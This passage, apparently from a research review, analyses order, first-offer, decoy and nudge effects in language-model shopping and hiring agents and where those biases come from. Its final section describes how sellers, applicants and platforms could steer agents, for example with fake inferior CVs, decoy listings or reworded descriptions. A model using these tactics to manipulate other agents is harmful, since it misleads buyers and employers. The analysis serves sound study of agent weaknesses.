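Thirty people made 50 choices each from the original pairs, and the order effect was 4 points, which was not statistically significant. On the same pairs, where people and models can be compared fairly, 13 of the 17 models had no significant order effect either. The models showed their strongest biases in the matched pairs, which people did not see. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* therefore goes too far on order when it concludes that agents are more easily swayed than people by every factor it measured.

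Other research has found weaker position effects in language models than in people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares how people and language models choose from a list, sometimes with counts of what others have recommended. When the order was random and nobody saw any counts, most models showed little position bias, while people showed more. Wadi and Ma also found that a low rank reduced agents' inspection of an option less than it reduced people's.

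The length of the list may explain the disagreement. People can easily read two product pages, but reading far down a long list is tedious and many stop early. Agents search more of the list, so they are less likely to favor products near the top for this reason, though they can still use order to choose between products they have read about.

### The first offer to arrive

In some markets, an agent has to ask for offers and decide when to stop waiting. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a market. Assistant agents act for customers who want, for example, a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with live music. An assistant searches for restaurants and messages them. The restaurants' agents reply with information or a formal proposal listing the dishes and the price. The assistant buys by paying for a proposal.

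Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of search result order by listing three identical businesses and changing only their positions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the third position 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for building contractors, compared with 33% for an unbiased model.

The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Agents accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first, and found the bias in every model they tested. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time.

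GPT-4.1 accepted the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage that falls below the range of 10 to 30. Those percentages match 9 and 2 purchases out of 15. If the samples were that small, one or two purchases could greatly change the multiple, though not the overall finding that early proposals usually won.

The preference for the first proposal is a different effect from position in a list, even though both favour whatever comes first. GPT-4.1 treated positions in the search results almost equally, so its preference for the first proposal cannot come from a general bias toward first position. The agent probably paid as soon as it had an acceptable proposal. If so, later proposals lost because the purchase was already complete, regardless of their quality.

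#### When an early offer is worth taking

Accepting an early offer is sometimes sensible, because waiting can cost time and the next offer may be no better. Let u be the value to the customer of the offer in hand, X the uncertain value of the next one, and c the cost of waiting for it. If the first offer stays open, waiting for one more is worthwhile only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost:

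E[max(X − u, 0)] > c

Bansal and colleagues define the customer's gain as the value of a suitable order minus its price, and set that value at twice the average price. If the average price is $10, a suitable order is worth $20, and a customer who buys one from the first restaurant for $10 gains $10. Suppose the next offer is certain to be suitable and equally likely to cost $8, $10 or $12. Waiting for it saves $2 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, so the expected gain from waiting is about 67 cents. An impatient customer could reasonably accept the first offer.

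By the same rule, an agent is wrong to accept the first offer without checking it. If the restaurant has no live music, the order is worth nothing to this customer, who would lose the full $10. The agent should then reject the offer, even if it never receives another.

In the simulation, each assistant was told to find the lowest price that met all the requirements, and customers' gains were calculated with no penalty for waiting, so an assistant should usually have waited for more proposals. The harm from not waiting depended on which businesses it was dealing with. When the system gave assistants the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They also did better than a random choice among suitable businesses, so they must have compared some of the options, perhaps using prices mentioned in messages before the formal proposals.

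When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals. This is plausible, but they did not test it by making the assistants wait before accepting a proposal. Most models still contacted only a few businesses from the longer list, so poor choices about which ones to contact could account for much of the loss.

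### Why the studies disagree on direction

Several models took part in more than one of these experiments, and their preferred position changed with the format.

| Model | Eight products on a page | Eight products in a text list | Two matched products in tabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | First | Second |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | First | Second |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | Third | Second |

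Whether a model favours early or late options depends on the combination of the model and the format in which it receives them, so a result from one format does not reliably predict the result in another. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first of two products 56.3% of the time in Buecheler and colleagues' text lists, but favoured the second by 39.5 points in ABxLab's tabs when ratings and prices were equal.

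The tabs may favour the second product because it is easier to buy. When an agent finishes reading the second page, that page is still open, so the agent can add the product to the basket with one click. To buy the first product, it has to switch tabs first. The second page is also the most recent text in the agent's prompt, which could also influence its choice. ABxLab's results cannot separate these explanations, because the product that the agent read last was also the easiest to buy. Sending the agent back to a neutral page before it chose would help to separate them.

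The direction of the bias also depends on how similar the options are. GPT-5 favoured the first product by 16.7 points in the original pairs but had no clear bias in the matched pairs. The average bias over many pairs can therefore change with the choice of products, even if the model and layout stay the same.

### Why order can matter inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. In each layer, every token collects information from other tokens through attention, a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much each token contributes. In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called the causal mask. Transformers also have a position encoding, which represents where tokens are or how far apart they are.

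*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses the effect of these two components mathematically. The causal mask favours early tokens, and the advantage grows from layer to layer. For example, suppose a text has three tokens, and each divides its attention equally between itself and everything before it. After one layer, the third token has drawn a third of its content from each of the three. But the second token is now half made up of content from the first, so after the second layer, the first token's share of the third token's content rises to 61%, while the second token has 28% and the third 11%. After another layer, the first token's share is 79%. Real models also carry each token's own content forward from layer to layer, which slows this build-up.

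Common position encodings have the opposite effect. They tend to reduce attention as the distance between tokens grows, which favours the end of the list because it is closest to the answer. Since the mask favours early tokens and the encoding favours late ones, tokens in the middle can miss out on both advantages. That would produce the pattern that Li and colleagues saw when they moved a document through a long prompt.

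*Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) adds a third component, the attention sink. Models often give a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text even if those tokens mean nothing. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises evidence that the early layers strongly influence which positions receive attention. A sink is a weak explanation for a bias towards the first product, though, because the first tokens in a shopping prompt usually belong to the instructions.

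The mathematics shows that a transformer can treat positions unequally before it has learned anything about beers or hotels, but not that this inequality causes the choices in the shopping experiments. Attention measures how much a piece of text contributes. That contribution can count against a product, so extra attention to a poor rating should make a model less likely to buy it.

The causal mask also creates an imbalance between the options. A model can use the description of the first beer on a list when it processes the second, but not the reverse. Only its representation of the second beer can therefore include a comparison between the two. This could help the second beer if it compares well and hurt it if it compares badly, so the imbalance does not predict a general bias in either direction.

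A proper test would change the mask or the encoding, keep the prompt the same and check whether the model chose a different product. Researchers have altered both components, as well as attention values, to try to reduce position bias. If these changes reduced the bias on questions about documents, that would support the explanation for how models find information, but researchers would still need to run the test with products to show that it also applies to how models choose.

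The differences between models are also hard to explain by architecture alone. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product page by 92.7 points, while GPT-4.1 Mini favoured the second by 34.9. OpenAI has not published the design of either model, but both probably have a causal mask, which cannot by itself explain opposite biases. Training probably determines how each model uses the unequal information that its architecture provides.

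## Where the effects come from

A language model could acquire decoy, compromise and position effects at more than one stage of training. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it written by people (pretraining). They then tune the resulting base model, usually on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning) and on people's ratings of its responses. The architecture affects what the model learns at both stages. Some of the behaviour may also be sensible, if the options are evidence of what the user wants.

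| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human choices in the training text | Base models show the effects, in the same direction as people and at a similar size |
| Tuning on instructions and human ratings | The effects appear or grow after tuning, and depend on the tuning data |
| Architecture | Models of the same design share an effect, whatever text they learned from |
| Reasonable inference from the options | The effects shrink when the prompt says what the user wants |

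The effects can have more than one cause. A model might learn to compare similar products from human text, for instance, and tuning might make it act on the comparison. The most useful experiments therefore change one possible cause and keep the others the same.

### Models before and after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, gave the same decoy questions to three base models and to tuned versions of each. The products were frying pans, phones, cars and homes, each with a price and a quality rating. The decoy was worse than the target on price, quality or both. They used four wordings and every order of the options. They measured the effect as the target's share with the decoy minus its share without it. The table gives the results in percentage points.

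| Model | Target is the more expensive product | Target is the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3), base | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002, tuned on instructions | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003, also tuned on human ratings | −2 | 8 |
| T5, base | 2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5, tuned on instructions | −18 | 20 |
| Mistral, base | 3 | −5 |
| Mistral-Instruct, tuned on instructions | 24 | −3 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning creates or strengthens human-like biases. Their evidence is much less consistent for the decoy effect than for the other two biases they tested, which concern gambles and logical arguments. Only three of the eight decoy scores for tuned models are clearly positive, and two of those (8 and 24) were statistically significant for some products but not others.

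Base DaVinci nearly always chose the last option. A model that does this, or that answers at random, picks the target in half of the two-product lists and a third of the three-product lists, so it would score about −17 whatever the products were. A rise from −17 towards zero may therefore mean only that tuning made the model's choices depend on the products.

A positive score is better evidence because it means the target's total share rose, which violates regularity. No base model had a significant positive score. This fits the idea that tuning brings out the decoy effect, but a base model that can barely answer the question is a poor test of what it learned from human text.

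Flan-T5's score of −18 has a different cause. Without a decoy, it chose the more expensive product almost every time, so the target had almost no room to gain. When Itzhak and colleagues added a decoy that cost even more, the model sometimes chose the decoy instead. This is the opposite of a decoy effect. It looks more like a simple preference for high prices than anything learned from human shoppers.

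GPT-4 had the largest score, 38 points, when the target was the more expensive product. When the target was the cheaper one, its score was only 5 points, which was not significant. OpenAI never released GPT-4's base model, so the result cannot show what tuning contributed. GPT-4's test also differed slightly because the prompt included an example of an unrelated choice, such as one between a white shirt and a black one.

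### Swapping the tuning data

Another weakness of comparing one base model with one tuned version is that a second tuning run on the same data can produce a different bias. Tuning involves random steps, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned T5 three times on identical data and got status quo bias scores of −0.01, 0.05 and 0.52, on a scale from −1 to 1.

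In the main experiment, the researchers tuned two base models, OLMo and T5, separately on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and Flan, a collection of language tasks, with three runs per combination. If the tuning data causes a bias, models tuned on the same data should show similar biases, whereas if pretraining causes it, the similarity should be between models with the same base.

The clearest example is belief bias, in which a person or model judges an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. A positive score in the table means the model accepted valid arguments more often when their conclusions were believable than when the arguments were about made-up things.

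| Base model | Before tuning | After tuning on Tulu-2 | After tuning on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Neither base model had much bias. Tuning produced one in both, but its direction depended on the base model and hardly at all on the tuning data. Tuning may still be what makes a bias visible, as *Instructed to Bias* found, but the 2025 results suggest that pretraining does much to determine which bias appears.

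Across 32 biases, the tuned models again resembled others with the same base more than others with the same tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of each group are more alike. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The base-model score is statistically significant but low, so the base model explains only part of the pattern.

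OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training data, so an effect that the swap attributes to pretraining could come from either. Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping in tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, whose architectures are much more alike, which makes the training data a likelier cause. To save money, the main experiment used a tuning method that updates only a small set of added weights, which might have preserved more of the base model than usual. Other developers had tuned the Llama 2 and Mistral versions in full, so the tuning method probably does not explain the grouping.

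More importantly, none of the 32 biases was a decoy, compromise or position effect. Itzhak and colleagues reused the 2023 tests of gambles and logical arguments but left out the decoy test. Their results make it more plausible that the decoy effect comes from pretraining, but they did not test this.

### What human ratings teach

Tuning on ratings usually takes the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare responses to a prompt and pick the best. Developers train a reward model to predict those picks, and then tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives each response y a score r(y) and assumes that people choose it from a set with probability:

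P(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

This is Luce's model again, so it assumes IIA. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how that assumption can distort what a model learns. Suppose 60% of raters want a short answer, 40% want a long one, and each rater picks at random among the answers of the preferred length. With one answer of each length, raters choose the short one 60% of the time, and it correctly scores higher, by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

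Now suppose every set contains two short answers and one long one. The short answers split their supporters and get 30% each, while the long one still gets 40%. To match those shares, the reward model has to score the long answer ln(0.4 / 0.3) = 0.29 higher than each short one. Tuning would then push the language model towards long answers, even though 60% of people prefer short ones.

Xu and colleagues reproduced this with a small language model as the reward model. The responses were GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the raters and chose one of GPT-4's longer answers about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests after training on pairs, but in fewer than half after training on sets with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. In those sets, the three GPT-4 answers split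 the 70%, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

This does not prove that RLHF gives models a decoy effect. The raters here violate IIA because similar answers take votes from each other, whereas a decoy helps the option it resembles. Standard RLHF also uses pairwise comparisons, which largely avoid the problem, although Xu and colleagues found that two less common training methods could fail even with pairs.

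A reward model scores each response independently of the alternatives, so it cannot have a decoy effect among responses. But the products in a shopping question are part of the prompt, which the reward model receives as input. If raters tended to approve of recommending the target when the prompt also listed a decoy, the reward model could learn that tendency and pass it on to the language model. Human ratings could therefore produce a decoy effect among products, whether or not the reward model assumed IIA.

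The closest evidence that tuning on human ratings can lead to the effects is the change from DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003, which OpenAI also tuned on such ratings. One decoy score rose from −13 to −2 and the other from −8 to 8. OpenAI has not published every difference between the two models, so the ratings may not be the cause.

### Testing a human theory of choice

If models learned their habits from human choices, a theory that explains people should also explain models. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tests one such theory, by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. It holds that people first sort a purchase into a category, such as a treat or a household staple, by recalling similar purchases. The category then determines how much they care about price and quality. For a product with quality q and price p, the value is:

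u = a q − b p

Here a is the weight on quality and b is the weight on price. Thinking of a jar of jam as a treat should raise a/b, which makes the premium jar more attractive.

Sentences that encouraged a focus on quality moved the models' choices towards the premium product, as the theory predicts. The theory attributes this shift to a weaker response to price and a stronger response to quality, but that was mostly not the cause. The researchers estimated how strongly price and quality affected each choice for the ten models whose scores they could read. Only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence showed both changes, and 25% would do so by chance if each change were equally likely to go either way.

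The models did seem to sort the purchase into a category, which was the first step. When seven of them were given eight example purchases before an unrelated one, they chose the premium option 49% of the time if all the examples were practical purchases and 74% of the time if all were treats. The extra sentences also had the most effect on products that were neither clearly treats nor clearly staples, and on cases where the model's choice was uncertain.

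This experiment changed the description of the purchase but not the two products, so it tested a different kind of context effect from the three covered here. It is still relevant to them because a model can make the same choices as people without weighing the attributes as people do. A human-like decoy effect therefore would not prove that the model had learned the process that produces the effect in people.

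The researchers suggest that models may be inferring what the user wants. This explanation is reasonable when the prompt mentions a treat, because the mention is evidence about the user. It is harder to apply to a decoy, which gives no reason to prefer the target to the competitor. Valkanova and Yordanov even stated in their prompts that both qualifications counted equally, and the decoy effect still appeared.

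Limited attention is another common explanation for context effects in people, and it suggests that more capable models should be less affected. The two largest of four Qwen models responded less to the added sentences than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma model responded about three times as strongly as the smallest. Written reasoning increased the effect in two of the four Qwen models and reduced it in none.

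### More sensitive than people

If the effects came from simple copying, models should also respond about as strongly as people do. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, published in PNAS in June 2026, found that they often respond far more strongly. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers a choice without removing any option. An earlier version of the work, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), gives detailed results for eight models, the newest of which is o3-mini.

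In one experimental game, a player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The player knows how many points each prize is worth, but has to spend points to see how many of each prize a basket contains. In one version, the game sometimes offered a basket as the default. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% of the time with it. When offered the default, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate.

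Accepting the default was still a good bet for a player who had not paid to look, because it was always the basket with the most prizes in total. The three models that always took it earned about 180 points, compared with 175 for people and 184 for perfect play. The difference between models and people was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the models' extra sensitivity lowered their scores.

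At the start of some rounds, the game suggested a random basket and revealed its largest number. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, and the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. Without suggestions, GPT-4o earned as much as people did, about 171 points, but with them it earned at least 12 points less. One large number is some evidence in favour of a basket, so inference can explain part of the response, but these models gave that evidence too much weight.

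When the suggestion came after the player had already chosen, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched only 13% and 15% of the time, less than half as often as people, so the models did not simply exaggerate human behaviour. According to the 2026 paper, some newer reasoning models came close to human sensitivity, but only in some set-ups and with a lot of computation. MIT Media Lab researchers also found that people were far less sensitive to ratings, prices and nudges than ABxLab's agents were.

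Cherep and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a tendency to please the user that models can learn from human ratings, may be one cause, but they did not test this. Their temperature setting could also explain some of the gap between models and people. They ran every model at a temperature of 0.2, which multiplies the differences between token scores by five. If a model had learned a human-like response to a nudge, such as a rise from 51% to 60% in a choice between two answers, the same scores would give a rise from 55% to 88% at that temperature. A bigger effect than in people is therefore evidence against exact copying, but a model could still have learned the underlying preference from human text.

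### Tricks that work only on people

Imitation would be harder to defend as an explanation if methods that influence people had no effect on models, or the opposite effect. In April 2026, Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian registered an experiment on this, titled *Agentic Marketing*. They planned to show 200 people and several language models ten pairs of lotteries, with one lottery in each pair strictly better than the other. Each pair appears once in a neutral format and once with a marketing technique applied to the worse lottery, such as a highlight, a preselected box or wording that makes people feel bad about declining. The main measure is how often people and models choose the worse lottery.

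The registration contains no results. Imas's *Human persuasion tricks may not work on AI agents* (May 2026) previewed work with Bursztyn and Jabarian that appears to be this experiment. Imas wrote that most such techniques "don't work with AI agents" but gave no figures, so the preview is weak evidence until the results appear.

Other studies are consistent with this. In *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight common sales techniques on four models. Only product ratings consistently affected the models as they affect people, while crossed-out prices and claims of scarcity had inconsistent or negative effects. Buecheler and colleagues also concluded that models responded selectively to sales claims and did not simply respond as people do.

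These findings and the nudge experiments seem to conflict because the tasks differ in what the chooser knows. A model that can see that one lottery is strictly better doesn't need a hint. In the basket game, the relevant numbers were hidden, so a default or suggestion was one of the few clues the model had.

Resisting a highlighted bad lottery would not protect a model from decoys either, because a decoy does not have to be tempting to work. In the hiring and traffic experiments, models rarely if ever needed to choose the decoy for it to help the target. A model that is good at spotting inferior options may be especially likely to notice that the target is better than the decoy.

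There is some evidence that imitation matters more where no answer is correct. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences, but often answered rationally on questions about beliefs. Choosing between a cheap product and a better one is a question about preferences, so better reasoning may not remove a habit learned from human choices. However, tuning on human ratings could also produce this pattern.

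### Recited examples

A model may also repeat a published result from its training data. The beers from the 1982 experiment appear in a well-known paper that many later texts describe. If a prompt lists the same beers, the most likely continuation may be the result in those descriptions, where the target gains. The model would then seem to have a decoy effect without comparing the beers. It could also err in the opposite direction, by recognising the example and avoiding the well-known mistake.

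A model can't recite a published experiment word for word if the products and numbers are new. Itzhak and colleagues replaced the original products with modern ones and took realistic prices from American shopping websites, and Peng and colleagues wrote new product descriptions. If an effect were strong with the 1982 numbers and disappeared with new ones, memory would be the likely cause.

A model can recognise the general format even when the numbers are new. It may have read that when a list contains two good options and an inferior copy of one, people choose the one that was copied, and it may apply that rule to frying pans or nurses. Researchers can test for this by placing the third option where the textbook rule gives no clear answer. Valkanova and Yordanov did so with dozens of candidates, and when both qualifications were measured in years, the strongest decoys were not the kind that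 worked best on the students in 1982. A model merely repeating the literature would have been less likely to produce that difference.

A more direct test would use a model with public training data, such as OLMo. Researchers could search the data for decoy examples, remove them, retrain the model and see whether the effect remained.

### The likely source of each effect

The best explanation so far for the decoy effect combines pretraining and tuning. The positive scores appeared only in tuned models, but the same kind of tuning gave very different results on different base models. Architecture probably makes the effect possible, because a model has to read the options together to compare them. In Rajput and colleagues' experiment, adding a label hardly changed the scores from a model that scored each option separately. But base models also read the options together and showed no clear decoy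 effect, so architecture alone is not enough. There is still no experiment that swaps tuning data, repeats the swap over several runs, and measures the decoy effect itself.

Where the compromise effect comes from is much less certain, because the comparisons of base and tuned models did not include it. Reasonable inference is a more plausible explanation for this effect than for decoys, since a middle option can be the safe choice. But it does not fully explain GPT-4's pattern in the hiring experiment. Simple imitation is no better an explanation, because the digital twins moved away from the middle option.

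Position effects have the strongest link to architecture, and they occur without instruction tuning. The base DaVinci model chose the last option almost every time, though that option probably also had the highest number, so the result may partly be label bias. Imitation of human choices is a poor explanation for an effect this strong, and for many models' preference for the second of two matched products.

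Some preference for the top of a list could be a reasonable inference, because websites often put the best results first. If so, the preference should disappear when the user says that position does not matter, but in Besbes and colleagues' test it did not. Architecture alone cannot explain which positions a model favours, since closely related models can favour opposite ones. Tuning one base model on several datasets and measuring its position effect after each would show how much of the direction comes from tuning.

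## How sellers, applicants and platforms could steer a model's choice

Sellers, applicants and platforms each control part of what a model reads before it chooses. A seller can add a listing, an applicant can send a second, weaker application, a platform can change the order of the options, and a fast bidder can make the first offer. Experiments have shown that changes like these affect models' choices, but they do not show that anyone steers a deployed system this way.

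### Who controls what

| Move | What the actor must know | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller adds an inferior listing | Which attributes the model compares, and which rivals it will see | A listing, plus any sales it takes from the target | Experiments in which researchers chose the whole list |
| An applicant sends a second, weaker application | How strong the rivals are on each qualification | A false identity and the risk of discovery | Experiments on decoys, but only a conjecture about applicants |
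| A platform changes the order | Which positions the model favours | Worse purchases, which may drive customers away | Experiments on position, and a simulation of the platform's incentives |
| A bidder replies first | That the agent tends to accept the first suitable offer | Software that replies quickly | An experiment with language models in a simulated market |

A decoy listing can work only if the model sees it together with the target and a competitor. On its own website, a seller controls the whole list and can use a decoy to steer buyers towards a more expensive product. On a marketplace, the platform decides which listings appear, so the model may never see the decoy, or may see it beside a rival that is better on every attribute. A seller could also list a superior product that is always sold out, known as a phantom decoy. This would require no stock, but phantom decoys worked less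 reliably than ordinary ones in the hiring experiment.

Valkanova and Yordanov suggested that applicants could add a fake, inferior CV, but did not test this. An applicant would find it harder to place a decoy than the experimenters did, because whether a fake CV works as a decoy depends on the rival's experience. Suppose the applicant has 3 years of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care. A fake CV with 2 and 4 years is worse than the applicant's on both counts but beats a rival with 6 and 3 on patient care, so it is a decoy. If the rival has 6 and 5 years instead, the fake CV is worse than both real ones on both counts, and candidates like that barely changed the models' choices.

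A fake CV with 2 and 6 years avoids this problem. No rival with less than 6 years of patient care can dominate it, so the applicant doesn't need to know the rivals' exact experience. But when both qualifications were measured in years, the strongest decoys were worse than the target on both, so the safest fake is probably not the most effective one. In a large pool, the fake could also help other applicants who are better qualified on both measures. The applicant also can't choose the order of the candidates, which strongly affected GPT-4's response to a decoy. If many people tried this, Valkanova and Yordanov expect recruiters to face a larger pool with lower average qualifications.

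A platform has an easier task because it can find the best position by trial and error, even though that position differs between models. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition and consumer regulator, describes in its *Online choice architecture discussion paper* (2022) how a business shows thousands of consumers slightly different versions of a website and measures the results. A platform could run the same test on shopping agents without knowing why one layout sells more.

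If agents usually accept the first proposal, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, a seller can gain an advantage by replying quickly. This tactic requires the least knowledge of rivals, but the advantage may not last because any seller can automate its replies.

### A market where platforms and sellers learn

Platforms and sellers might exploit an agent without planning to. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulates a market with six sellers, one platform and one shopping agent. No language model takes part. The agent is a formula that gives each product i a utility:

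U(i) = α q(i) − β p(i) + B(i)

Here q(i) is quality, p(i) is price, and B(i) is the sum of the agent's biases. The weights are α = 0.15 and β = 0.30. The agent then chooses with probabilities given by the exponential formula that language models use to choose tokens, at a temperature of 1.

| Bias | Added utility | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the top three places | 0.90 | Purchases by language models in Besbes and colleagues' mock shop |
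| First place, in addition | 0.40 | Tests of how well models find information in long texts |
| Last place | 0.15 | The same tests |
| Platform's badge | 1.20 | Studies of human customers |
| Optimised description | Up to 0.50 for each of three levels | Research on language models' cognitive biases |
| Decoy | 0.40 | Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, and research on people |

The platform chooses how much its ranking depends on sellers' bids rather than quality, which product gets the badge, and whether to use a decoy. Each seller chooses a bid and how heavily to optimise its description. The platform and sellers all learn by Q-learning, an algorithm that tries actions and keeps a running estimate of what each one earns. Affonso ran the market 100 times, for 20,000 rounds each, and measured consumer surplus as the quality of the purchased product minus its price.

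| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the separate effects simply added up, consumers would lose 17.4% when both sides learned. Affonso calls the additional loss of 19.7 percentage points "vertical tacit collusion", because a platform and its sellers, which occupy different levels of the market, exploit the same agent without communicating.

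In the simulation, position bias alone produced a loss of 29.4%, and the decoy alone produced none. Adding the decoy to the other three types of bias changed the loss from 37.5% to 37.1%. These results are only weak evidence that real decoys are harmless, because the simulation gives the highest bidder a bonus of 0.40 instead of adding an inferior product. That bonus would raise a product's share from 50% to 60% in an otherwise even choice between two. Its size is also uncertain, since Itzhak and colleagues' decoy scores ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative.

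### How much of the harm is assumed?

Quality and price have little effect on what the agent in this simulation buys. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and costs 0.49, which gives it a utility of −0.012 before any bias. The worst has a quality of 0.20 and costs 0.32, which gives it −0.066. The difference is 0.054, although Affonso puts it at about 0.15. First place adds 1.30, which is 24 times the 0.054 difference.

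Affonso defends this imbalance by pointing out that Claude Sonnet 4 bought from the top row of the mock shop 77% of the time. That figure supports a large position bonus. The log-odds of 77% are 1.21, so a bonus of 0.90 is slightly cautious. But the 77% figure doesn't show how strongly the model responds to price or quality.

The simulated agent has roughly the position bias of a real one but is far less sensitive to price. In the simulation, moving into the top three offsets a price increase of 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 units. A seller whose product made that move could therefore raise its price from 0.41 to 3.41, more than eight times the original, without losing any sales. In the mock shop, moving to the top row offset at most a little more than a doubling of the price.

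With every bias removed, the agent would choose almost at random. The formula then gives a consumer surplus of about 0.14, which is lower than the 0.191 consumers get when the platform and sellers both exploit the biased agent. The high surplus in the fair market comes mostly from the platform putting the best product first for an agent that follows the ranking. (The formula reproduces the reported 0.303 if the best product also has the badge.) Affonso's test of an agent without biases, in which the harm disappeared, therefore compared one nearly random agent with another.

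The paper's other checks do not fix the problem. With every bias set to 0.30, consumers still lost 12.3%, but 0.30 is more than five times the whole range of quality and price. Affonso also tripled the weight on quality by dividing the biases by three, and found a loss of 15.7%, but first place was still worth about 0.43, eight times that range. When Affonso cut the biases by 95%, first place was worth about as much as the difference between the best and worst products, and the loss was 1.6%. A useful shopping agent would respond strongly to quality, and none of these agents did.

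The claim that the platform and sellers do more harm together has a separate weakness. The platform earns money only from the winning seller's bid. In the condition where only the platform learns, the sellers never bid, so the platform earns nothing from any ranking and has no feedback to learn from. The 27% loss in that condition therefore can't come from the platform discovering a profitable strategy, although Affonso describes it that way. Without a meaningful figure for the platform alone, the additional 19.7 points are hard to interpret.

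Affonso also reports a sharp threshold in the weight a platform gives bids when it ranks products. Sellers' learning helped consumers by 7% to 9% when that weight was fixed at 0.67 or less, but consumers lost 69% when the ranking depended on bids alone. However, sellers have little reason to bid, because winning with even the lowest bid costs 0.30 and their margins are only 0.27 to 0.34. If nobody bids, any weight below 1 ranks the products purely by quality, and a weight of 1 leaves them all tied. The threshold may therefore partly depend on how the program breaks ties.

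A platform that takes a share of each sale does less damage. The loss when both sides learned fell from 37.1% to 14.3% with a 10% commission, and to 10.0% with a 20% commission. Affonso says real platforms normally charge 10% to 30%, so the 37.1% loss applies to an unusual platform.

The size of the harm therefore depends largely on the assumption that position outweighs price and quality. The simulation better supports the narrower claim that an agent that follows the ranking makes purchases only as good as that ranking, and that a platform paid by bidders has a reason to make the ranking worse. Neither the platform nor the bidders need to know that the agent has a position bias.

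### Rewording a listing instead

A seller who cannot control the list can still change the text of its own listing. In *Bias Beware* (2025), Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues tested such changes on six models from 2024 and early 2025, including Llama 3.1 (405B) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model received ten invented products in random order with a broad request for suggestions, such as "I'm looking for coffee machines", and could recommend any number of them. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite one product's description with a sales technique and to paraphrase the others so that the first would not stand out in style. They repeated each test 100 times.

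The table shows the change in how often models recommended the product, in percentage points. Each range covers the models with a significant change.

| Technique | Coffee machines | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity with other buyers (social proof) | +10 to +20 | +14 to +22 |
| Claimed discount | +10 to +37 | +18 to +22 |
| Limited stock (scarcity) | −14 to −22 | −17 to −23 |
| Reserved for select customers (exclusivity) | −24 to −30 | −16 to −46 |

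These averages overstate the effect on a typical product because they include only the products whose rate changed significantly, often three to eight of the ten. Still, social proof consistently helped and scarcity hurt across models of very different sizes.

The scarcity result seems to conflict with Buecheler and colleagues' finding that a low-stock message was worth a small price premium, but their models had to choose between two otherwise matched products. A model that is given ten different products and doesn't have to recommend any particular one can treat low stock as a reason to leave a product out.

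A claimed discount could also raise a product's recommendation rate more than a real price cut. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, halving the price raised the rate by about 1 point among the three products with a significant change. Advertising a discount without lowering the price raised it by 37 points among five coffee machines. This was probably partly because the request was broad and did not tell the model that the buyer cared about price. In preliminary tests with requests such as "show me products under $200", the models mostly sorted by the stated constraint, so persuasive wording may have less effect when the request is more specific.

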